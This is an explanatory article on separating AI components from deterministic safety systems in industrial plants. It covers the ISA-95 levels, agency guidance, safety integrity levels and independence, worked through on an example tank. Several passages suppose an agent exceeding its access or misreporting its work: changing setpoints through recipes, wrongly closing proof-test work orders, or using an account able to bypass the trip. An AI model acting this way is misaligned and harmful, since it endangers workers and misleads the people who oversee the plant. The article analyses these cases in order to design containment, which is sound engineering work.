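# Keeping AI components apart from deterministic safety control in industrial plants

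## The layers of plant software and where AI is used in them

Factories and process plants run on several layers of software. Industrial computers in the lowest layer read sensors and move valves and motors many times a second. Business systems in the highest layer plan orders and purchases weeks or months ahead. A safety system runs alongside the lower layers and stops equipment before it hurts anyone. Engineers build that system, and most of the ordinary control around it, from deterministic logic, which always gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state, within a known time.

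AI components, meaning parts of the plant software whose output comes from a trained model, do not fit that description well. A model can give a wrong answer when an input is unlike anything in its training data, its makers often cannot explain why, and developers of large language models usually build in some randomness deliberately. Even so, companies are adding AI components to their plants for forecasting, fault-finding, scheduling and paperwork. Keeping AI apart from safety control means arranging a plant so that people can use these components but the plant's safety does not depend on them being right. How hard that is depends on where in the software a component sits and what it can change from there.

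### From sensors to business planning

One example is a small plant that bottles a corrosive cleaning liquid. Its one tank has a cross-section of 2 m² and overflows when the liquid reaches 4.00 m. The tank feeds a packaging line, and mobile robots carry the full pallets into a warehouse. Ordinary control keeps the liquid well below the rim. If that fails, a separate safety trip shuts the inlet valve when the liquid reaches 3.80 m, an action engineers call a safety function. The space between the trip level and the rim holds 0.20 m × 2 m² = 0.4 m³, so the valve must close before another 400 litres enter the tank.

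Engineers usually describe the software of an industrial plant with ISA-95, a standard from the mid-1990s also known as IEC 62264. The International Society of Automation (ISA), which publishes the standard, based it on the older Purdue Reference Model and sorted plant activities into five levels.

Level 0 is the physical process, here the liquid rising in the tank and the bottles moving down the line. Level 1 consists of the sensors and actuators, including the tank's level gauge, inlet valve and pump. Level 2 is automatic control, typically by a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats a fixed cycle of reading the sensors, running its program and driving the actuators. The tank's PLC compares the measured level with a setpoint, the level it has to hold, and opens or closes the inlet valve accordingly. Operators watch the process on screens. The *Guide to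 Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how they use the same screens to adjust setpoints and other controller parameters. In larger plants, a central control server sends setpoints to many controllers at once.

Level 3 covers running production over a shift or a day. At this level, the manufacturing execution system (MES) schedules which batch goes through which machine next and records the result. Level 4 is business planning, and its main tool is the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which keeps records of orders, purchases, stock and accounts.

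Two further systems manage goods and machines, and ISA-95 places inventory movement and maintenance at level 3. A warehouse management system (WMS) records where each pallet is, reserves stock for orders and assigns transport jobs, in the example to the mobile robots. A computerised maintenance management system (CMMS) lists each machine with its service history and spare parts, and issues work orders to technicians.

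The levels differ most in speed. *ISA-95*, a short description from the OPC Foundation, the industry group behind a widely used standard for exchanging plant data, gives time scales of fractions of a second for level 2, seconds to days for level 3, and days to months for level 4. "Real time" means a few seconds after the event at level 3, but daily or a few hours after the end of a shift at level 4. A wrong entry in the ERP system can therefore go hours without affecting physical operations, while a wrong setpoint takes effect almost at once.

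These systems pass orders down and reports back up. Suppose a customer orders forty pallets. Stock is too low, so the ERP system issues a production order, which the MES breaks into job orders. The OPC Foundation's *OPC 10031-4 ISA-95-4 Job Control* (2024) describes a job order as a request for one unit of work, typically the smallest item in a work schedule. A job order can also list the people, equipment, physical assets and materials needed, according to the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95 Overview*. Here, one job order is for filling the tank and another is for running the packaging line. The MES passes the recipe values to the control system, whose PLCs control the filling, while the WMS sends robots first for empty bottles and then for full pallets. If the CMMS shows that the filling machine is due for service that afternoon, the MES has to plan around it. After each job, a job response reports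 the work done, and the ERP system books the new pallets into stock.

Data no longer always move through this hierarchy one level at a time. Bujari, Calvio and colleagues (2023), in *A Layered Architecture Enabling Metaverse Applications in Smart Manufacturing Environments*, describe a shift to sharing data across all levels, with some of the less time-critical control moving to virtual PLCs in the cloud. They add that the old hierarchy is still very common in production. ISA defends it, arguing that the levels let engineers say where one system ends and the next begins. Network security uses the same divisions. NIST recommends a buffer network between the business systems and the plant, so that all traffic between the two passes through services that the company can monitor.

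### Where AI is used, level by level

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published official guidance on AI in such plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the security field's name for programmable systems that sense or change the physical world. CISA wrote the guidance with the Australian Cyber Security Centre, in collaboration with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, Cisco, four security firms and several Australian infrastructure operators contributed.

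The guidance is voluntary and overrides no existing law. NSA (2025), announcing it the same day, advised integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The agencies define AI broadly enough to include ordinary ladder logic (a common way of programming PLCs) and even some safety systems, but their advice concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents.

The agencies list examples of AI use for each level of the Purdue model. Their level numbers differ from those in ISA-95, so this section gives both.

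| Part of the plant | Level in ISA-95 | Level in the joint guidance | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | 1 | 0 | Supplying data to train predictive models or to spot deviations |
| PLCs | 2 | 1 | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state |
| Distributed control systems, operator screens, SCADA (central monitoring and control of scattered equipment) | 2–3 | 2 | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
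| MES, historians (archives of plant data) | 3 | 3 | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
| ERP and other business systems | 4 | 4–5 | Agents and language models for business workflows, analysis of plant data together with business data |

"AI at level 1" can thus mean a model inside a PLC to one engineer and a smart sensor to another. It is safer to identify systems by name than by level number.

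Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 of the agencies' scheme, close to the sensor data. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the plant has exported. CISA presents these as established and potential uses and gives no count of plants, so the list shows which uses are plausible at each level, not how common they are. Surprisingly, the entry for PLCs includes small models that help maintain a safe state, although the agencies write elsewhere that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. The two statements are compatible because a small predictive model is not a language model, but they leave many cases in between unaddressed.

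### Four roles for an AI component

The agencies' list sorts AI by where it runs, which is an incomplete guide to the harm an agent can do. An agent is an AI component that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, and it can run on an office server and still have a login to the MES. AI components can instead be sorted into four roles by what they can change, which is a better measure of the harm they can do.

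The mildest use of AI is advising. The component reads data and gives advice, such as a warning that the bearing of the tank's inlet pump will probably fail within a month, and a person decides what to do. Wrong advice can still do harm, either because someone follows it or because operators come to rely on the model and overlook what it has missed, a danger that CISA points out. But a component that only advises doesn't need access to the control network. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and gives it no standing connection into the plant.

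An AI component can also file transactions in business systems: a purchase order in the ERP system, a job order in the MES, a transport job in the WMS, or a work order in the CMMS. Each of these is only a record, but other software and people act on it. The transport job sends a robot across the warehouse floor, and once a person or a program marks a work order as complete, no technician is sent.

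An AI component that changes setpoints takes part in controlling the process. It changes only the target, not the PLC's program or any limits its programmers put in. If the PLC accepts a setpoint of 3.90 m for the example tank, it will keep filling past 3.80 m, and the safety trip will have to act.

AI changes control most deeply when it writes control code, because that code replaces the program the PLC runs in every cycle. The new program may lack the old one's setpoint limits, and a fault in it may appear only months later, under a rare combination of inputs. CISA expects equipment makers to offer more devices with AI functions for engineering and modifying control. Many PLCs have an older, mechanical safeguard against unwanted program changes, a key switch. NIST advises leaving the key in the "Run" position, on both PLCs and safety systems, except while someone is actively programming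 them.

CISA uses a simpler division between passive and active systems. Passive systems make recommendations, which can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Active systems influence control directly, and the agencies urge caution with them because problems can escalate before operators notice. An agent that files transactions, such as releasing a job order, does not fit either category well, because it acts without an engineer reviewing a recommendation but does not control equipment directly.

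*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of agent ability, from tools that help a human operator to agents that improve themselves. For safety, an agent's ability matters less than its access, because even a crude agent can cause a flood if it can write to a PLC, while any agent that can only read data remains an adviser.

### What agents are built to do

*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of what researchers have tried. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as language models. The team searched four literature databases in September 2025, found 2,341 distinct records and kept 88 publications, each describing a concrete agent built around such a model. They recorded every purpose that each publication gave evidence for, which produced 230 entries in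 total. User assistance accounted for 30.9% of these entries, process optimisation for 16.1%, monitoring for 15.7% and control for 10.0%.

In an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents, which Henkel and colleagues use as their baseline, planning made up 35.6% of the purposes and user assistance did not occur. Newer agents are used less for core production control and more for helping the people who run it. Henkel and colleagues suggest unreliability as one possible reason, since a model that sometimes produces false information or gives different answers between runs is poorly suited to planning.

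The 10.0% for control is a share of all the purposes counted, and most of these agents have several. Counted by publication, 23 of the 88, or about one in four, include control among their purposes, compared with 71 that include user assistance. The purposes also do not show which of the four roles an agent plays. An agent for "user assistance" might answer questions or file the operator's work orders, and 73 of the 88 agents communicate with external systems in some way.

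Few of these agents had reached working plants. Three quarters of the publications describe systems between laboratory validation and demonstration, and only eight (9.1%) describe something nearer to operational use. Henkel and colleagues caution that companies have reasons not to publish their working systems, so the true number is probably higher. The publications also extend beyond manufacturing. The largest group covers power grids, cloud computing and transport, while 19 publications deal with production and seven with logistics. The collection is therefore decent evidence of what researchers attempt, but it reveals little about what factories run. A year after that search, Ren and colleagues still describe industrial applications as at an early stage and often tied to workflows that people define in advance.

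### One agent with tools in four systems

Ren and colleagues describe agents by area of business. Management agents draw on ERP data, manufacturing agents connect to the MES and the control system, and maintenance agents use maintenance and spare-parts systems. The example plant instead has a single agent with tools in its ERP system, MES, WMS and CMMS. The agent can read stock and orders, release and reschedule job orders, dispatch robots, and open or close maintenance work orders. It has no tools in the PLCs or in the safety controller, the separate certified PLC that operates the trip at 3.80 m.

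Such an arrangement is attractive because it is fast. When a vibration alarm comes in from the inlet pump, the agent can open a work order in the CMMS, move the afternoon's filling to the next morning in the MES, hold back the robots in the WMS and change the delivery date in the ERP system, all within about a minute. A planner working by telephone might need an hour. But if the alarm was false, or the agent attributed it to the wrong pump, all four systems now contain the same mistake, and a clerk who compares them will find no discrepancy.

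An agent with no tool in the PLCs can still affect them indirectly. The MES passes recipe values down to the control system, and in this plant one of those values is the tank's level setpoint. An agent that can edit a recipe can therefore change the setpoint without connecting to a controller. An engineer may also ask the agent to draft a new program for the packaging line and then load it by hand.

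An AI component can therefore reach the equipment through advice that operators follow, records in any of the four business systems, setpoints sent via the MES, or code. The plant's designers have to decide which of these paths an AI component may use and what stops a wrong action on each.

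## Safety functions and safe states

No matter how an AI component might cause the example tank to fill too far, the trip at 3.80 m is the last automatic barrier before an overflow. The trip is a safety function, a specified action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. Equipment is in a safe state when the hazard in question is under control. For tank overflow, this means that the inlet valve is closed and the liquid is still below the rim.

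Three standards set most of the rules for safety functions. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants, and ISO 13849 covers machine controls. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the first two. All three concern functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2005) gives the example of a temperature sensor that switches off an electric motor before it overheats. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to respond to anything. IEC gives primary importance to removing hazards by design. For example, a tank too large for any delivery to overfill would not need a trip.

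### From the sensor to the closed valve

IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the first part of IEC 61511, counts every device from the sensor to the final element as part of the safety system. The safety controller sits between the sensor and the final element, which is the device that acts on the process, here the inlet valve. In a machine, the chain can run from the roller of a position switch to the main contacts of a contactor, the heavy switch that feeds a motor, according to *ISO 13849-1:2023*, a summary from the US standards institute ANSI.

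In the worst case, the tank's inlet valve is fully open and no liquid leaves. Liquid enters at 0.02 m³/s and the tank's cross-section is 2 m², so the level rises at 0.02 / 2 = 0.01 m/s. It takes 20 seconds to rise the 0.20 m from the trip level to the rim.

Suppose the gauge smooths out ripples, so it takes 2 seconds to register a new level. The safety controller repeats its program every 0.1 seconds. If the signal reaches 3.80 m just after the controller has read it, the controller reads the new value in the next cycle and switches its output at the end of that cycle, at most 0.2 seconds later. This cuts the current to a small pilot valve. The compressed air holding the inlet valve open escapes, and a spring pushes the inlet valve shut in 8 seconds. The whole sequence takes at most 10.2 seconds. Even if liquid kept entering at the full rate until the last moment, the level would stop at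 about 3.90 m.

The valve takes up most of that time, so a faster controller would hardly help. An inaccurate gauge is a bigger problem than a slow controller. If the gauge reads 5 cm low, the trip starts 5 seconds late.

The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to define each safety function in detail. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an explanation from DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, lists what each definition needs. The tank falls under IEC 61511 instead, but the list works well for it too.

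| Item | The tank's high-level trip |
|---|---|
| Triggering event | The gauge reads 3.80 m or more, or its signal leaves the valid range |
| Reaction | The safety controller cuts the current to the pilot valve, and the spring closes the inlet valve |
| Safe state | Inlet valve closed, liquid below 4.00 m |
| Permitted response time | 15 seconds, which leaves 5 for an inaccurate gauge |
| Operating modes | All, including cleaning and filling by hand |
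| Loss of electricity or air | The inlet valve closes |
| Demand rate | About once in ten years |
| Conflict with other safety functions | None with the present equipment |
| Restart | A person resets the trip after finding the cause |

The last row matters because a trip that reset itself would reopen the valve as soon as the level fell, even though the original fault remained. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises against self-resetting trips unless their use is justified.

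### Why safety logic is deterministic

The output of deterministic logic depends on its internal state as well as its inputs, even in a program as small as the trip. At a reading of 3.70 m, the inlet valve may be open or closed, depending on whether the trip has acted since the last reset. The controller stores this in a single bit, so a tester who knows the bit and the reading can determine the one correct output.

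Deterministic behaviour makes testing manageable. A tester feeds in 3.79 m, 3.80 m and the signal of a broken wire, and one correct result for each is enough as long as the program and the hardware stay the same. If a component answers partly at random, a tester needs about 3,000 tries without a failure for each case to conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand tries.

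A known response time matters just as much, because a correct command to close the valve is useless after 25 seconds if only 20 are available. The controller's fixed cycle sets a maximum delay, which the designer can subtract from the 20 seconds.

Engineers also need to be able to read the logic. They usually write safety programs in limited variability languages, a term from IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the definitions part of IEC 61508. One of these languages is the ladder diagram, which looks like a wiring plan of switches and relays. A second engineer can check such a program line by line. ISO 13849-1 allows a shortened development procedure when a program in such a language uses validated function blocks and runs on verified hardware because, as DGUV explains, the program typically does little more than connect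 inputs to outputs.

A trained model can also be deterministic. If its weights are fixed and it has no randomness, it will always give the same output for the same input. But its rules come from training, and no engineer wrote them down for another to review. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, add that even a deterministic model can seem non-deterministic in a complex environment. They propose an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, so that operators can act early. A conventional safety controller handles emergency shutdown, closing the valves when hydrogen reaches its lower flammability limit, 4% in air, regardless of the forecast.

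A deterministic program can still be unsafe, because it can carry out a wrong specification every time. Suppose the designer of the tank measured the trip level of 3.80 m from the outlet pipe, but the gauge measures from the tank floor, 0.25 m lower. Someone correctly converts the figure to 4.05 m for the specification. The program passes every test against that specification, but the liquid reaches the rim at a gauge reading of 4.00 m, so the trip never acts.

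Mistakes of this kind are common among known failures. HSE studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced each one to the stage at which its primary cause arose. IEC (2022) gives the results:

| Stage | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |

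Nearly two thirds of the causes were therefore in place before the equipment entered service. With only 34 incidents, the percentages are rough, and a collection of failures can't show what share of all specifications are wrong. Still, the incidents suggest that checking a program against its specification does not address the largest group of causes. Some specifications also omit a function. For example, if technicians clean the tank with a hose that bypasses the inlet valve, the tank can overflow even if the trip closes the valve on time.

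Engineers call these systematic failures, as opposed to random hardware failures such as a spring breaking from fatigue. Nobody can generally calculate the probability of a systematic failure, as IEC acknowledges in the 2010 standard. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes reviews, tests and change procedures against them, and limits its probability calculations to hardware.

### Safety integrity levels and proof tests

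How reliable the trip must be depends on how bad an overflow would be and how often the trip would be needed to prevent one. The standards express the required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that rarely have to act, each level corresponds to a range of PFDavg, the average probability that the function fails when needed. For functions that act often or continuously, it corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a certification company, reproduces both sets of limits from IEC 61508. The risk reduction in the third column is 1 divided by PFDavg.

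| SIL | PFDavg | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

In an example from IEC's 2022 overview, an unprotected hazard would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 would lengthen that interval to about 800 years. According to the table, this is a SIL 1 function.

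Calculating PFDavg for the tank's trip starts with dangerous undetected failures. The controller detects a broken gauge wire and trips because the signal leaves its valid range, but an inlet valve stuck open goes unnoticed because the valve is meant to stay open for years at a time. λ_DU is the rate of these undetected failures, which technicians find only in a proof test repeated at interval T.

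The trip has a single channel, with one gauge, one controller and one valve, so a dangerous failure in any of them disables it. At a time t after a successful test, the probability that such a failure has already happened is 1 − e^(−λ_DU × t). While λ_DU × t is small, this is very nearly λ_DU × t. The probability therefore climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λ_DU × T, and its average is half the final value:

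PFDavg ≈ λ_DU × T / 2

If a trip has a dangerous undetected failure rate (λ_DU) of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failure on demand is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻³. The trip would fail on about one demand in 114, which is in the range for SIL 2.

The average is close to the 10⁻² limit for SIL 2, but the probability of a hidden failure rises between tests. It passes that limit after 5,000 hours, or about 208 days, so the trip is less reliable than its level suggests for the last five months before each test.

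The 2 × 10⁻⁶ is the sum for the whole chain, which might consist of 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the gauge, 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the controller and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the valve. These three figures are invented, but HSE describes actuators as frequently the most unreliable part of a trip. With this split, a controller that never failed would reduce PFDavg only from 8.8 × 10⁻³ to 8.3 × 10⁻³.

The formula also assumes that each test finds every hidden failure and that repairs take no time. If a technician feeds a false high-level signal into the controller and checks only that its output switches off, the test covers 5% of the failure rate and does not check the gauge or the valve. HSE therefore recommends testing the trip from end to end, in the conditions it would meet in a real emergency. Postponing a test also raises PFDavg, because it lengthens T.

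A SIL 2 claim requires more than a PFDavg in the SIL 2 range. IEC 61508 also sets requirements for fault tolerance, automatic fault detection and software development. The level applies to the complete safety function, so a trip with a valve sold as "SIL 2" may only reach SIL 1 if the gauge is poor or the tests are too far apart.

A safety function can also rely on human action, but the reliability figures are much worse. HSE typically assumes that an operator will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. It accepts a rate as low as one in a hundred only where a plant takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. At one in ten, an operator would fail more than eleven times as often as the tank's trip, and 20 seconds is very little time to notice an alarm and shut a valve by hand.

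### From demands to hazardous events

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. HSE puts a function in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year. In this mode, a simple product gives the hazardous event frequency:

hazardous event frequency = demand rate × PFDavg

For the tank, a demand occurs whenever ordinary control lets the level reach 3.80 m. HSE does not let a plant claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years, for an ordinary control system. One demand in ten years is therefore a reasonable assumption for a well-run tank. The expected frequency of overflows is then 0.1 × 8.8 × 10⁻³ = 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or about one in 1,100 years. More frequent demands raise this frequency in proportion, even if the trip is unchanged.

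A tank overflow is a hazardous event, which IEC defines as an event that may result in harm. Whether it causes harm depends on whether anyone is next to the tank and whether they can get away.

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand overestimates overflows when demands are frequent. At 20 demands a year, it predicts about 0.18 overflows a year. But the trip develops a hidden dangerous failure only 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ≈ 0.018 times a year, and each failure can cause only one overflow before it is found and repaired. With frequent demands, the failure rate therefore limits the number of overflows, so the standards use dangerous failures per hour instead. This changes the rating, since at 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour the same gauge, controller and valve fall into SIL 1.

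Many machine guards belong in this second group, because workers open them several times a shift. ISO 13849-1 covers only functions that are demanded more than once a year or act continuously, and refers designers to IEC 61508 for the rest. The border is less clear in process plants. NTNU and SINTEF (2025), a Norwegian university and a research institute, note that IEC 61511 permits either measure for high-demand functions without saying how to choose. A company could therefore get a better grade by choosing the more favourable measure.

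### When stopping is not enough

IEC defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC [equipment under control] when safety is achieved". A note adds that some safe states exist only while the equipment is continuously controlled. The tank's safe state doesn't need continuous control, because a closed valve stays closed without power or attention.

A stamping press is similar to the tank. Once the ram, the part that strikes the metal, has stopped, it can no longer crush a hand. IEC's 2005 report describes a similar case, a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover by more than 5 mm must cut the motor's power and apply a brake, stopping the blade within one second. On a hydraulic press, however, cutting the power may not stop the ram. If only hydraulic pressure holds the ram up and that pressure drops with the power, the ram sinks. DGUV mentions non-return valves directly on the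 cylinder and additional mechanical brakes as ways to deal with a loss of energy.

Switching everything off can cause an accident in a chemical reactor whose reaction releases heat. Closing the feed valve keeps more material out, but the material already in the vessel keeps reacting. Without cooling, it gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat faster. The safe response is to stop the feed but continue cooling and stirring until the reaction finishes or operators inject a chemical that stops it. The reactor cannot stay safe on its own until then. HSE advises measuring what protects the vessel as directly as possible. A pump sensor may show that the pump is running when a blockage has stopped the cooling water, so it is better to measure the water's flow. Torque is likewise a better measure of stirring than shaft rotation, because it drops if the blades fall off, while the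 shaft keeps turning.

The tank needs a fail-safe design, which brings the equipment to its safe state when a part fails or the power fails. The spring on the tank's inlet valve does this by closing the valve. The right direction for a spring depends on the hazard, so one on the reactor's cooling-water valve should open it. The reactor needs a fail-operational design, which keeps a function working after a fault, for instance with a second cooling pump and an emergency power supply. This is harder to achieve because the protection depends on water, electricity and machinery that a single event may disable together. The reactor needs it only until a runaway reaction is no longer possible.

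A safe state is safe only with respect to a particular hazard. When a mobile robot's scanner detects a person ahead, the robot brakes, because standing still prevents a collision. But a robot that stops in a fire exit blocks the way out. The plant can require the far side of the exit area to be clear before a robot enters, so that the robot never has to wait there. The robot could still stop in the exit, because its emergency stop has to work everywhere and its motor could break down there. Routing robots away from fire exits prevents most of these blockages, and a brake that can be released by hand helps with some of the rest, because people can then move the robot.

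Two safety functions can also require opposite actions at the same time. Suppose the plant adds a vessel that mixes acid with water, which produces heat. If the vessel overheats, its safe response is to drain 1 m³ of liquid into the tank through the tank's inlet valve. But if the tank is already at its trip level, its own safety function holds that valve shut. Each function is correct on its own, but the plant can't carry out both. ISO 13849-1 requires designers to set priorities between functions that can conflict, so that nobody has to decide during the emergency. They might let the vessel drain because they judge boiling acid to be worse than a spill.

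Preventing the conflict would be better, either with a separate emergency tank for the vessel or with an interlock. An interlock blocks an action that could start a hazard, whereas a trip responds once a limit has been passed. Because a cubic metre raises the tank's level by 0.5 m, the interlock would allow mixing to start only if the tank was below 3.30 m, and would keep other liquid out until the batch was finished.

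Idle equipment may not be in a safe state. With the pump off and the inlet valve open, nothing flows into the tank, but flow will begin at the next start command. Holding the last good value may not be safe either. Many controllers can keep their last output when they lose contact with the rest of the system. If that output was "inlet valve open", a tank at 3.00 m with its outlet closed reaches the trip level 80 seconds later. Software engineers often respond to a bad change by restoring the last version that worked, but in a plant this brings back the old settings and not the old liquid level. If the level is at 3.95 m, the inlet valve has to be closed before anyone restores the previous recipe.

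## What independence between safety and other software requires

The estimate of one tank overflow in 1,100 years multiplies how often the level reaches 3.80 m by how often the trip fails. That is correct only if the fault that lets the level rise does not also disable the trip. Suppose the PLC and the trip read the same gauge and close the same inlet valve. If the gauge sticks at 3.20 m, the PLC keeps filling towards its setpoint and the trip never acts. If the valve sticks open, neither can close it. Every dangerous failure of the gauge or the valve then leads to an overflow, unless someone notices in time. At the failure rates assumed earlier (0.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for the gauge and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for the valve), such failures occur (0.6 + 1.3) × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ≈ 0.017 times a year, or about once in 60 years.

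The tank therefore needs two gauges, and two valves in series on its inlet. The PLC controls filling all day with one gauge and one valve. The trip uses the other gauge and the other valve, which stays open for years unless the trip closes it. Independence means that a failure or change in one part does not cause or hide a failure in another. Separate gauges and valves provide only part of that independence.

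| Kind of independence | What the tank's trip needs | A fault that the other three kinds would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Its own gauge, safety controller and valve | Vapour from the corrosive liquid damages both gauges in the same month |
| Execution | Its own processor, or a share of one that other programs cannot disturb | An endless loop in a packaging program on the same processor keeps the trip from running |
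| Network | A connection that only a few named machines can use | A contractor's cable lets every office computer send messages to the safety controller |
| Authority | A short list of people who can change its program, settings or bypasses | A planner's account, which an agent also uses, has permission to bypass the trip |

Under IEC 61511, a company can build the process control system, the ordinary controllers and operator screens that run production, to the same standard as the trip. Otherwise, it must keep the two separate enough that no failure in ordinary control compromises the trip. The standard also forbids sharing a device whose failure would both create a demand on the safety function and disable it, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable. A single gauge serving both the PLC and the trip would be such a device.

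Some connections are still useful. The PLC can read the trip's gauge and raise an alarm when the reading differs from that of its own gauge by more than 5 cm. This can reveal a stuck gauge within hours, long before the next yearly proof test. The PLC can also have a contact in the wire that powers the trip valve, in series with the safety controller's contact. Opening either contact closes the valve, so a wrong command from the PLC may stop production but cannot hold the valve open against the safety controller.

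### Common causes

Engineers call failures that disable several parts for a single reason common-cause failures. Even a small share of them changes the arithmetic. If two protective layers each fail once in 100 demands and are independent, both fail together once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 demands. Now suppose that 5% of the failures have a cause that disables both layers. These shared failures alone have a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, or five in 10,000 demands. The other 95% can still coincide by chance, which adds (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. With β for the shared fraction and p for each layer's probability of failure, the general formula is:

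probability that both fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The total is 5.9 in 10,000, or about one in 1,700. A third layer with the same weakness would lower this only to about 5.0 in 10,000, while reducing β to 1% would lower it to about 2 in 10,000. Removing shared causes therefore lowers the total more than adding similar equipment does.

IEC 61508 contains a checklist for estimating β. It gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, depending on factors such as separate cabling and different technology. A single plant rarely has enough double failures to check the estimate, so β is often the least certain number in the calculation.

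The test schedule can link two layers even when they share no causes of failure. If each layer's probability of a hidden failure rises from zero to 2% between yearly tests, it averages 1%. When technicians test both layers on the same day, the two probabilities peak together, and the chance that both layers have failed averages 0.02² / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Testing them six months apart lowers that average to about 0.8 × 10⁻⁴.

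Besides corrosive vapour, a fault in their built-in software could make both of the tank's gauges wrong, as could a technician who calibrates both against the same wrong mark. Buying a radar gauge for the PLC and a pressure gauge for the trip makes a shared software fault unlikely, but the technician can still miscalibrate both. An agent that wrongly marks both proof tests as complete in the CMMS would also be a common cause, although it has no connection to either gauge.

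### Two programs on one computer

IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, requires designers to develop every program on a safety controller as safety software unless they can show that the ordinary programs do not interfere with the safety program in space or time. Interference in space means one program overwrites another's data, for instance by changing the stored trip level from 3.80 m to 4.80 m. Interference in time means one program occupies the processor or locks a shared resource for so long that the other runs late. If a production report stretched the safety controller's cycle from 0.1 to 15 seconds, the trip could close the valve after the tank had overflowed.

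Some certified controllers nevertheless run safety and other software on one processor. *SIMATIC Safety System* (2019), a certification report from the German testing company TÜV SÜD, explains how a Siemens controller does this. The report calls a unit "interference free" if it does not put connected units into a faulty state even when it fails. The controller provides this protection by processing the safety program in two different forms, one of them coded, and comparing the results, rather than by relying on the operating system or a second processor.

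A simple form of such coding multiplies every number by a constant, say 1,009. A trip level of 380 cm becomes 383,420, and the sum of two coded numbers is also a multiple of 1,009. If a hardware fault flips one bit, the number changes by a power of two. No power of two is a multiple of 1,009, so the next check finds the error. The Siemens controller also tests itself and monitors the order in which the program runs.

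Separate input and output modules provide another check. If valid messages from the processor stop arriving, the output module switches all its outputs to zero, which closes the tank's trip valve. TÜV SÜD concluded that engineers can change the ordinary programs at any time without affecting the safety functions, and that changing the safety program requires a password. It approved the system for functions up to SIL 3, provided that zero is the safe state. The tank's valve meets this condition, but a pump that must keep running to cool a reactor does not.

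None of this finds a mistake in the specification, such as the trip level of 4.05 m in the earlier example.

### Values from ordinary software

When a safety program needs a value that only ordinary software has, programming tools keep the value's origin visible through its data type. PLCnext's *Exchanging Data between Controller and Safety PLC* states that the variables the two controllers exchange always have ordinary data types, never safety types. The Siemens manual *Safety Mechanisms* requires programmers to convert such data into safety types inside the safety program and, if necessary, to check its plausibility there. Conversion changes only the data type, so any protection against a wrong value has to come from the check.

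The tank's pressure gauge illustrates how much a check can achieve. It measures the pressure at the tank floor, and the safety program divides by the liquid's density to get the level. Suppose the plant bottles two versions of its cleaning liquid, with densities of 1,100 and 1,250 kg/m³. The MES records which version is in the tank and could send its density to the safety program through the PLC.

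A range check in the safety program would reject any value outside 1,100 to 1,250, including zero. But if an agent edits the wrong recipe, the MES could send 1,250 when the tank holds the lighter version, and that value would pass. The calculated level would then be too low, and the trip would not act until the true level was 3.80 × 1,250 / 1,100 ≈ 4.32 m, which is above the rim.

It is safer for the safety program to always use a density of 1,100, whatever value the MES sends. With the heavier version, the trip then acts at a true level of 3.80 × 1,100 / 1,250 ≈ 3.34 m. The plant loses 0.46 m of usable height, or about 900 litres, whenever it makes that version, but no value from the MES can delay the trip. If the plant needs that space, it needs a density sensor that belongs to the safety system.

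### Zones and conduits

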